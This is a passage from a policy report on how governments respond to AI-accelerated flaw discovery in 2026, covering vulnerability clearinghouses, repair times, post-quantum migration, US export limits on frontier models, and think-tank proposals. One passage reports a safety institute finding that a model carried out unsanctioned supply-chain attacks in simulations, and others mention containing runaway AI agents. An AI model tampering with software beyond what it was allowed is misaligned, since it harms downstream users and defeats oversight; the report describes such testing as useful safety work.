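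Experts also disagree about whether a central office can say which flaws to fix first. Government analysts may know that a foreign state is preparing to attack power companies, which a small power company could not discover alone. But Moussouris calculates that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive to federal agencies depend on the organisation applying them. The same flaw may be urgent for a bank that runs the software on its public website and unimportant for a hospital that runs it only on an isolated machine. Gold Eagle would do better to send out the facts about the threat, along with a temporary measure for anyone who cannot patch, and let each organisation decide what to fix first.

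A large store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for thieves. Officials said in July that they were designing a way to share details of flaws without leaks. Companies also fear the consequences of reporting flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that firms had too little detail about their legal protection, particularly when a flaw had no fix. The administration relies for that protection on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has extended only until 11 December.

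Officials could answer several of these doubts with figures. Moussouris wanted them to record, before Gold Eagle began, how long patching took and what share of flaws were repaired, so that people could later tell whether it had helped. Counting the reports received would not be enough, because the count would rise as AI found more flaws, even if nobody repaired any.

### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

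The NSA helps protect American systems and breaks into foreign ones. An unpatched flaw in a widely used product could help with both jobs, but the agency cannot keep exploiting it once it is repaired everywhere. The NSA had to be consulted on Gold Eagle's design, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, helps run the scheme. A researcher might reasonably ask whether a flaw reported for repair could first be used in an intelligence operation.

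The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the maker submits it to a board of intelligence, defence and civilian departments. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. But the NSA serves as the board's secretariat, and agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can restrict what the board may disclose.

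There is a serious case for keeping some flaws. A flaw in a foreign military network may reveal preparations for an attack, and disclosure would end that access without protecting many Americans. The case becomes weaker as AI makes it easier for others to find the same flaw. If the chance that someone else finds it is *p* each month, the chance that someone finds it within *n* months is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

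If, for illustration, an adversary has a 2% chance each month of learning about a flaw the board keeps secret, the chance over a year is 22%. At 10% a month, it is 72%. The board could once expect to keep such a flaw secret for years, but an adversary might now learn about it before the next annual review. The board could shorten the interval between reviews to three months without a new law.

CSIS recommends that the government not keep secret any flaws it discovers while reviewing frontier models before release, because Chinese models are close behind and could find the same flaws within months. This makes sense for these flaws, because if an American model can find one in a 30-day review, its future customers and the next open-weight model probably can too. The recommendation does not cover flaws that agencies find by other means, which the board would still have to judge case by case.

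Gold Eagle has some protection from this conflict. The Software Engineering Institute must avoid conflicts of interest because it is a federally funded research centre, although the Defense Department sponsors it. CISA has long-standing disclosure rules. But the National Law Review found after the launch that the administration had not explained how it would keep submitted flaws confidential or set priorities. Officials could promise in writing to report every valid flaw to the affected product's maker within a few days, and to bar intelligence agencies from using it in the meantime. An inspector general could check the access records. Without such a promise, the researchers with the most valuable findings have a good reason to avoid Gold Eagle.

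### Britain's repair times and the size of the backlog

Britain has published better figures on repair than the United States. The UK government's vulnerability monitoring service scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness. When it finds one, it tells the organisation how to fix it and keeps checking until the fix is made. The government's February 2026 press release, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, reports that the median repair time fell from 50 days to eight.

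That figure covers only weaknesses in the domain name system, the internet's address book, where a mistake can let an attacker send visitors to a fake website. For other weaknesses the median fell from 53 days to 32. When Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the 50-to-eight figure in October, he applied it to "identified weaknesses" in general. An organisation can often repair a domain record by changing a setting, without testing software or restarting a machine, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital can repair its scanners.

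The figures came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they cannot be a result of the newest models. The government credits automatic detection, clear instructions and persistent follow-up, all of which other countries could copy cheaply. In hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, staff have since used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which the government then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

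The relation between discovery and repair is simple when both are steady:

open flaws = flaws found per day × average days to repair each one

The table applies this to a rate of ten flaws a day, which is realistic because the British service resolves about 400 a month, or 13 a day. It uses Britain's median repair times in place of averages.

| Type of flaw | Found per day | Days to repair | Open flaws |
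|---|---|---|---|
| Domain flaws, old repair time | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Domain flaws, new repair time | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Domain flaws, discovery doubles | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Other flaws, old repair time | 10 | 53 | 530 |
| Other flaws, new repair time | 10 | 32 | 320 |
| Other flaws, discovery doubles | 20 | 32 | 640 |

Faster repair cuts the backlog of domain flaws from 500 to 80. If discovery doubles, the backlog rises to only 160, and discovery would have to rise more than sixfold to bring it back to 500. For other flaws, one doubling leaves more open than before repair sped up. A doubling is plausible, since Mosk estimated that Glasswing members' disclosures rose by about 120%.

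These results also assume that the repair team can keep up. If it can fix only 10 flaws a day and AI finds 20, the backlog grows by 10 every day, and each new flaw waits longer than the last. The team then needs more people, or it has to leave the less dangerous flaws unrepaired.

A larger backlog of known flaws isn't always worse than a smaller one, because the flaws existed before anyone found them and an attacker with a similar model might have found them first. Neither government publishes the most important number, which is how many serious flaws remain unrepaired on systems that attackers can reach.

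### Where public money would help

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, made one of the first spending proposals after the Mythos announcement. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro asked Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using frontier models to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. They argue that this cost is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars the country loses to cyberattacks each year. If the annual loss were $20 billion, the programme would pay for itself by preventing 2.5% of one year's losses.

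A matching programme stretches public money and discourages applicants who do not value the help, but it also favours organisations that already have a budget. A large electricity company could easily pay its share, while a rural hospital might have to decline. Congress could waive the match for small public services. It could also let recipients spend the credits on engineers as well as model usage, because otherwise much of the $500 million might go on finding flaws that nobody has time to fix.

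CSIS proposes a broader programme for the organisations that market incentives reach last. It wants public and private money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and experts to write custom repairs for old industrial equipment. It also wants federal officials and the Glasswing companies to agree on minimum security standards, which six months later would apply to government contractors and all software the government buys. This would cost little and need no new law. Private customers such as hospitals buy the same products, so improvements made for the government would often protect them too.

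The CSIS report received funding from Google.org, and Google sells security products and takes part in Glasswing. That is a reason to scrutinize who would set the purchasing standards, since large suppliers could write rules that smaller competitors cannot meet.

The June order does not require CISA's help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to be free, and few of these organisations have anyone who can use a frontier model. A free service like the British one would suit them better. CISA would scan their systems, send one clear instruction at a time and follow up. Community banks might need the least extra help because many rent their main systems from a few suppliers, so one supplier's patch can protect hundreds of banks. A water utility with its own industrial controls may need an engineer to visit.

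Support for open-source maintainers would reach the most people per dollar, since thousands of products can contain the same library. Moussouris wants governments to fund the people who make the repairs, and suggests requiring companies that sell closed software to spend a share of their profits on the free code they use. She also wants governments to consider making commercial vendors liable for faulty software. Governments could fund grants from existing budgets, but they would need legislation for the spending requirement and the liability rule. AI usage credits alone do little for a volunteer who also has a job, and who may need a salary or a second maintainer more than additional bug reports.

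Replacing old systems is the most expensive option, but sometimes the only lasting one. A government could limit the cost by first funding the replacement of equipment that has no available patch, can't be isolated and would endanger people if it failed. It could require grant recipients to keep the new equipment up to date so that the same problem doesn't return in fifteen years. CSIS suggests that smaller organisations can avoid some replacements by moving their data to large cloud services, which give every customer the same professional defence. A clinic could move its records this way, but it would still have to secure or replace on-site equipment such as scanners.

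### Upgrading cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a software update comes from its maker. It is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and door locks, so replacing it takes much longer than patching an ordinary flaw.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, but urged industry to upgrade quickly. They did not name the affected systems or give technical requirements or a timetable (The Paypers, 2026). The vagueness encouraged rumours. Experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026).

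Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond today's machines. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts think the attack falls well short of breaking either standard. Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that it is unclear whether the joint statement referred to this work.

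The reason for hurrying is that adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. A message is at risk if:

years it must stay secret + years until the upgrade > years until someone can break the old method

Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 20 years and does not upgrade until 2035. The last records it sends under the old method would have to stay unreadable until 2055. An important difference from an ordinary flaw is that no later upgrade can protect copies an adversary has already made.

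Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, sets deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin report that the most important systems must change their key-exchange methods by 2030 and their digital-signature methods by 2031, and that the whole transition must be finished by 2035. Britain's NCSC asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that military and intelligence systems face an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027 under the NSA's list of approved algorithms.

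Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is slow even when the new one is ready. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old one, including inside products it bought. Both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm, so a bank cannot switch off the old one while its customers' devices still need it. Some devices check their software with a key fixed in the hardware at the factory. The NSA warns that such parts may be impossible to update after purchase, in which case the owner has to replace the device.

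AI can search code for old algorithms and help rewrite it, but it can't change a key fixed in a chip. The NSA suggests isolating and monitoring systems that can't be changed yet, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agency also accepts longer versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure.

Anthropic's result complicates the advice because it slightly reduces long-term confidence in the methods organisations are moving to. The NSA has left those standards unchanged, and organisations that wait would stay on older methods already known to be vulnerable to quantum computers. They would be better protected by buying systems that can change algorithms again, with enough memory and processing power for a replacement nobody has designed yet. Governments can require this in contracts now. A water pump controller bought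 in 2027 without this capability could still be in service in 2042, seven years after the final deadline.

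## What countries that depend on American models can do

Much of this repair work relies on models that a few American companies run on their own servers. In June 2026, governments and companies abroad learned that the US government could end their access overnight. Since then, they have been looking for ways to keep that access or manage without it.

### The June restrictions

By early June about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anyone could use Fable 5, the public version, from 9 June.

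On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. This is a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable or Mythos models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Americans could still use the models under the letter, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

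Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Commerce had sent companies such letters before, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It treated the AI model itself as a controlled technology and remote use of the model as an export. Commerce had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

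Allies got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* said it had "zero chance" of getting one. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reddie (2026) describes the partners as major American firms and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and organisations abroad still had no access to either model.

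OpenAI's case was legally different because no licence requirement backed the government's request. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, although its own tests had put the model below its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, after 19 days. Some accounts, including *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), say officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June, but OpenAI's limits lasted until 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company got a "green light" only on 7 July, after more government testing. A White House official replied that companies need no such permission. That is legally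 correct, but OpenAI had still held back its model for about two weeks at the government's request. Foreign customers also have no order to challenge in court when the government only makes a request.

### Britain's testers lose early access and regain it

The next dispute was about testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model when it was released.

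On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, again reportedly without AISI's involvement. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies not to share the models abroad until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

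The block was only partial, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. American officials have good reason to want findings like this.

The White House reversed its position after Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

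Britain got its access back as a favour, so a later official could withdraw it. Even a rule that Americans test first would leave AISI less time. If US agencies use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model a week later, AISI has a week for work that may need a month. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and he wants compulsory testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company hand over a model that Washington had told it to keep in the United States.

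### What defenders abroad lose

A foreign defender that loses access to Mythos still gets the patches that Microsoft or Apple makes with the model. But it can no longer use Mythos to examine software that no American company will check, such as a tax authority's own code or the control system of a national railway.

Attackers do not face the same limits, because they can download open-weight models or use ordinary commercial accounts, as the Chinese state hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 did. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that a country can lose access to the best models for defence while its attackers keep models that are nearly as good.

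The loss depends on how long the wait lasts. In the illustrative case used earlier, a defender with prompt access had a one-month lead over attackers, and a 19-day wait would use up more than half of it.

The direct harm in June was probably small. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and most attackers get in through unpatched systems and weak passwords. The disruption was more serious for organisations that had built their daily work around the two models. Those that bought access through a large cloud company lost it when everyone else did, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic. Plans for a technical failure at a supplier did not help either, because Anthropic's service was working but the law prevented the company from providing it.

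### The options and their costs

No single measure replaces American models. The table uses Woodward and Rogoyski's rough costs where they give them.

| Option | Cost | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access by agreement | Concessions to Washington | Sudden withdrawal | A later administration may ignore it |
| Joint testing | Part of a testing budget of tens of millions of dollars a year | Early warning of new abilities | Needs early access to the models |
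| Pooled purchasing | Shared among the buyers | Price and bargaining power | An export order overrides the contract |
| Open-weight models run at home | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign service | The models are months behind the best |
| Adapting an open-weight model for national needs | Under $10 million per model | Local languages and neglected tasks | Adds little against the strongest attackers |
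| Training a national frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Dependence on foreign developers | Still needs foreign chips |
| Specialising in testing or verification | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Influence over developers and Washington | Others may build the same skill |

Woodward and Rogoyski rule out a national frontier model for almost every country. They cite estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year. A country that spent $1 billion on a run would need $2.4 billion to $3.5 billion to match its rivals a year later. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power that frontier AI uses.

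Building last year's model is much cheaper. According to a 2024 estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a $1 billion run would cost about $350 million a year later. But a country can already download for free a Chinese model six or seven months behind the frontier. Paying $350 million for an older one makes sense only as insurance in case Chinese companies stop publishing theirs, or as a way to train engineers.

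Running a downloaded model on domestic computers is the most practical fallback. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, which completed one simulated attack in ten. Large clusters cost $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 processors, so 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at the same rate. Further copies, secure buildings and skilled operators make up the rest of the cost.

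Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights of their fallback model on their own machines, because a state can block a download site as easily as it can block a service. In July the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and China could restrict future ones itself. Governments should also practise switching to the fallback, so that losing an American model slows their defenders but doesn't stop them.

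They suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice, choosing different countries means using one American and one Chinese supplier, but few Western governments would let a Chinese company process details of weaknesses in their power grid. Such a government could instead use two American developers and run a Chinese open-weight model on an isolated network. This would protect it against an order aimed at one company, like the one in June, and it would still have the open-weight model if Washington restricted all American developers.

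Their cost estimates are only order-of-magnitude figures, and their argument generalises from one episode in June that ended within three weeks. The fallback is cheap enough to be worth having even if that episode was an exception. They also judge that spending on basic security almost certainly protects a poorer country better than spending on training models.

### Whether middle powers can bargain

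Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the Commerce letter, describes two paths for "middle powers", countries with some influence but no frontier developer. They can align themselves with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. Or they can coordinate with other middle powers.

Chatham House accepts that aligning with the United States brings real benefits but warns that it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It prefers that countries coordinate with each other. Members of an existing network, which includes Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, already share information about AI risks and could use the network to exchange warnings and send response teams across borders. They could also bargain as a bloc with developers, which want trusted customers and do not want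 the systems they depend on to collapse. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host a private channel for use in a crisis.

Bargaining with AI companies has had some success. After talks, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, and OpenAI agreed to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. But in June the US government stopped Anthropic from serving foreign customers, even though the company wanted to. Bargaining with companies is of little use against an export order, so middle powers also need something to offer that the US government wants.

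Britain's experience with AISI suggests that countries that depend on American models may get more of what they ask for if they offer something useful in return. Britain's request for an exemption in June failed, but its lobbying over testing in the autumn succeeded. The two requests differed in many ways, but in the second Britain was also offering AISI's help with testing. AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, and it found problems in models that American companies were about to sell.

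Testing may become less distinctive as more countries do it. CEPA notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes, and that developers could face competing standards. Small countries would do better to divide the work. One could test attacks on power systems, for example, while another tests models in its own language. Narayan has suggested that Britain use its experience in chip design to specialise in verification, or checking that AI systems comply with agreed rules. This is a long-term bet because the market for verification barely exists yet.

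A written agreement would be worth more than any of these informal advantages. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exemptions for allied defenders and a remedy if access ends. If an administration wants the world to use American AI, it has a reason to consider such an agreement, because allies who fear losing access might build their own systems. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe responded by paying for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

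Such an agreement should at least cover national cybersecurity agencies, hospitals and power companies. Commerce already wrote a narrow exemption for named American partners in its 26 June letter. It could add the cyber agencies of close allies to a similar list without reopening a model to the public.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States on AI more closely than almost any other country. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, produced an open-weight model family called Falcon, and agreed a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

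This did not secure an exemption in June, since the letter covered every foreign person. The Emirates can run Falcon or another open-weight model on their own machines during a freeze, which most countries cannot do on that scale. But the chips are American, so Washington could still slow the expansion of data centres there. India has focused on models for Indian languages, which it uses in health and education. These models serve needs that American companies neglect, but they do little for cyber defence.

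### Britain's programme

Britain is combining cheap fallback capacity, testing and ordinary security work. It has promised £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and British firms are building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, and the government does not claim that it will catch up.

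Britain's main cyber defence project is Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to build automated defence on a national scale. The NCSC supplies the central platform and data, and companies build the tools, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. AI agents would look for weaknesses and respond to attacks as they happen. The latest Budget includes £154 million for cyber defence, of which £60 million is the first funding for Cyber Shield. If the companies build their agents on American models, another order like the one in June could disable parts of the shield. The NCSC could prevent this by requiring every tool to work with a second model that Britain runs itself.

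Ministers have also invited businesses to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* lists its three commitments, none of which depends on a foreign model. Companies that sign agree to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free warning service, and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. The supplier commitment matters most, because a supermarket or car maker can press hundreds of small suppliers to improve.

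Under measures Narayan announced in October, the government will speed up its use of frontier AI to find flaws in its systems, as well as repairing them faster. The NCSC, AISI and the culture department will also work out how to contain an AI agent that gets out of control. New reporting duties remain a proposal. The more the government uses frontier AI on its own systems, the more it would lose in another freeze. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times story, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of that risk in August.

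The UK government has not yet published its National Cyber Action Plan, which is meant to bring all this together. It first intended to publish the plan by the end of 2025, then postponed it in July 2026 and again in November. Officials now aim for 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). A House of Lords committee said in November that the government "appears complacent" about risks including foreign cyberattacks.

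The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the plan will ban public bodies and critical infrastructure operators from paying ransoms, and mentions £90 million for smaller businesses. Ministers announced the same sum for the same purpose in April, so it may not be new money.

### The European Union's programme

The EU has more money and a larger market than Britain, but its plans for cyber defence with frontier AI are at an earlier stage. On 7 July ENISA (2026) published initial recommendations for national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers on preparing for "machine-speed threats". It described them as incomplete and said it would align them with a forthcoming European Commission action plan. Since ENISA can only advise, the effect of its recommendations will depend on what the Commission and national governments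 fund.

The Commission responded to the June order by calling security a shared concern and objecting to measures that discriminate against partners. It has more influence over American companies than Britain does because it can enforce EU rules on the models they sell in Europe. But it cannot use those rules to make Washington allow the sales.

The larger EU investment is in computing. The InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and support four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 processors. One American site already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and Europe has to import the processors, so the gigafactories are unlikely to close the gap in training frontier models.

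The gigafactories would be much more useful as a fallback for defenders. Kimi K3 needs 64 processors, less than 0.1% of those in one gigafactory, and processors already installed would keep running if the United States stopped exporting new ones. The Commission could reserve a small share of each site for national cyber agencies, store several open-weight models there, and have ENISA organise regular drills in which member states work without their American models for a day. Smaller members would gain the most because they could not easily afford the staff for their own system.

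## What think tanks proposed and what governments adopted

Much of the advice on keeping access to American models comes from think tanks and universities. Governments do not have to follow it, and those that adopt similar policies may already have had the idea. The value of such advice depends on what think tanks can do that others cannot, and on how their proposals compare with what officials later did.

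### What think tanks do well

Officials spend most of their time on current problems, and a leaked plan for a future crisis can look like settled policy. Think tanks can plan for future crises early and in public. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) did so for the research organisation RAND in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They expected attackers to use AI systems that could plan and carry out cyberattacks, though they did not know how soon. To help officials prepare, they wrote questions to guide decisions in seven areas: private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without a review by other agencies. A prepared list of questions would have given officials a reason to ask first how the restriction would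 affect allies and American customers.

Think tanks can also draft measures that no single government has a reason to write. California, New York and the EU each have their own risk-reporting rules, and a developer that proposed a common standard would seem to be writing its own regulations. IAPS has drafted a standard designed to work under all three sets of rules, for reporting the risks of models that developers use only internally.

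A developer's staff may not want to describe weak security to a regulator in an official meeting, and officials may not want to speculate on the record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting of about fifty experts from universities, industry and government in Washington on 17 July 2025, without saying who held which opinion. Participants said many developers protected their model weights about as well as a university or start-up would. They also worried that the centre now called CAISI lacked the staff and money to explain new models to the rest of the government.

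The Federation published the account only in January 2026. Its finding that attackers mostly used AI to improve familiar methods, such as deceptive messages and stolen passwords, has held up well. Participants also thought AI agents were too unreliable for long tasks, but in April Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack. A short summary within a few weeks of the meeting would have been more useful to officials.

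Exercises can show whether a plan works. In a wargame, people play the officials, companies and attackers and make decisions as an invented crisis unfolds. Hodgson and colleagues recommend that policymakers keep running wargames, and the Federation suggests adding AI agents to existing cyber exercises. A think tank could begin one with an AI agent that has broken into a hospital billing company, then ask the people playing the developer, CISA and two state governments who has to report the breach to whom. The players would soon find the gaps between the reporting laws, with no real patient records at risk.

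Outsiders can criticise the government more freely than its employees can. In November two former officials told the Associated Press about CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House, but asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). In the same article, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said under her own name that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such institutions.

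### The IAPS playbook seven months later

In May 2026 IAPS published *After Mythos: A National Security Playbook for Frontier AI*, by Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino. It contains ten recommendations, most of them for the White House and federal agencies. Several match instructions in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026.

The ratings in the table cover the main request in each recommendation as of 6 December 2026. "Partly adopted" includes cases where the president ordered work to begin but agencies may not have finished it. "Unknown" mostly covers private agreements and security work, which can leave little public evidence.

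| Recommendation | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect model weights and data centres from theft and sabotage | Partly adopted | The memorandum ordered security partnerships with willing companies |
| 2. Gather more intelligence on foreign AI | Partly adopted | The memorandum made this a priority but set no warning thresholds |
| 3. Automate cyber defence | Unknown | The NSA has reportedly tested military networks with Mythos, but the fate of the proposed joint pilot with CISA is unclear |
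| 4. Automate safety and security research | Unknown | Developers may have promised computing power privately |
| 5. Make the intelligence director's office the hub for information on AI risks | Not adopted | The government built Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, around the Treasury and CISA |
| 6. Test models that companies use only internally | Unknown | Officials reportedly prefer models close to launch, but CAISSI's own agreements may go further |
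| 7. Give AI agents on federal networks identifiers | Not adopted | A House bill would have CISA help agencies track and control their agents |
| 8. Improve testing and accredit outside auditors | Partly adopted | The memorandum ordered standard testing methods, and six companies accepted outside audits, without federal accreditation |
| 9. Prepare for AI crises | Partly adopted | The memorandum ordered work on a reserve of outside experts, but no emergency council |
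| 10. Give CAISSI a statute and at least $84 million a year | Not adopted | A House committee approved a bill with $20 million a year |

The closest match between a proposal and a government policy concerns theft. Rosen and Covino proposed that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its existing work with industry to frontier developers and data centres. The memorandum gave the NSA and three other parts of the government 120 days to form such partnerships through the same centre. The partnerships may include shared intelligence on threats, joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff.

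Rosen and Covino proposed a corps of vetted specialists whom the government could quickly hire as temporary employees in a crisis. The memorandum told the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, to start work on a similar "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". The White House order of 2 June also gave that office 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The memorandum has no equivalent of Rosen and Covino's other idea, a council that would meet whenever an AI incident passed a set level of severity.

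The memorandum's 90-day and 120-day deadlines had passed by the end of October. Much of the work depended on funding, and agencies may classify the results, so the four partial adoptions are better evidence of what the White House wanted than of what agencies achieved.

Companies went further on auditing than the government did when six of them signed the September accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Federal accreditation would have helped customers tell strict auditors from lenient ones.

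The bill on AI agents is one of four that House Republicans introduced in November. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that it would help agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit each one's access and shut it off if necessary. Another bill would let CISA recruit specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, which overlaps with the expert reserve.

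### The information hub and CAISSI's budget

Rosen and Covino chose the intelligence director's office as the hub because it already collects classified information about threats. CAISSI would have added what it learned from developers and outside testers. The office would then have sent warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry.

The proposed hub would have handled software flaws and also told defenders which attackers were using AI and how. Gold Eagle, the government's choice, handles the flaws but does not replace that warning service. It is the better place to send reports of flaws, because researchers might hesitate to send an unpatched flaw to an intelligence office.

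In October Trump gave the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, a central role by naming him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other named members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. The task force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and public interest groups, but Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible part in it. Clayton's appointment brings the government closer to the IAPS proposal but does not create the hub, because the task force coordinates policy, while the hub would send out warnings every day.

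Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to put CAISSI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it through 2032. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to provide the money separately. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it after conceding that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed.

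The playbook's $84 million is about four times the bill's $20 million and close to the budget of Britain's AISI. Rosen and Covino link the figure to the duties the administration has given the centre, but they do not break it down into staff, computing and secure buildings. A legislator would need that breakdown to defend the larger sum.

The administration has instead changed who controls the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move does not provide the statute or the money that IAPS requested.

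### Adoption does not prove influence

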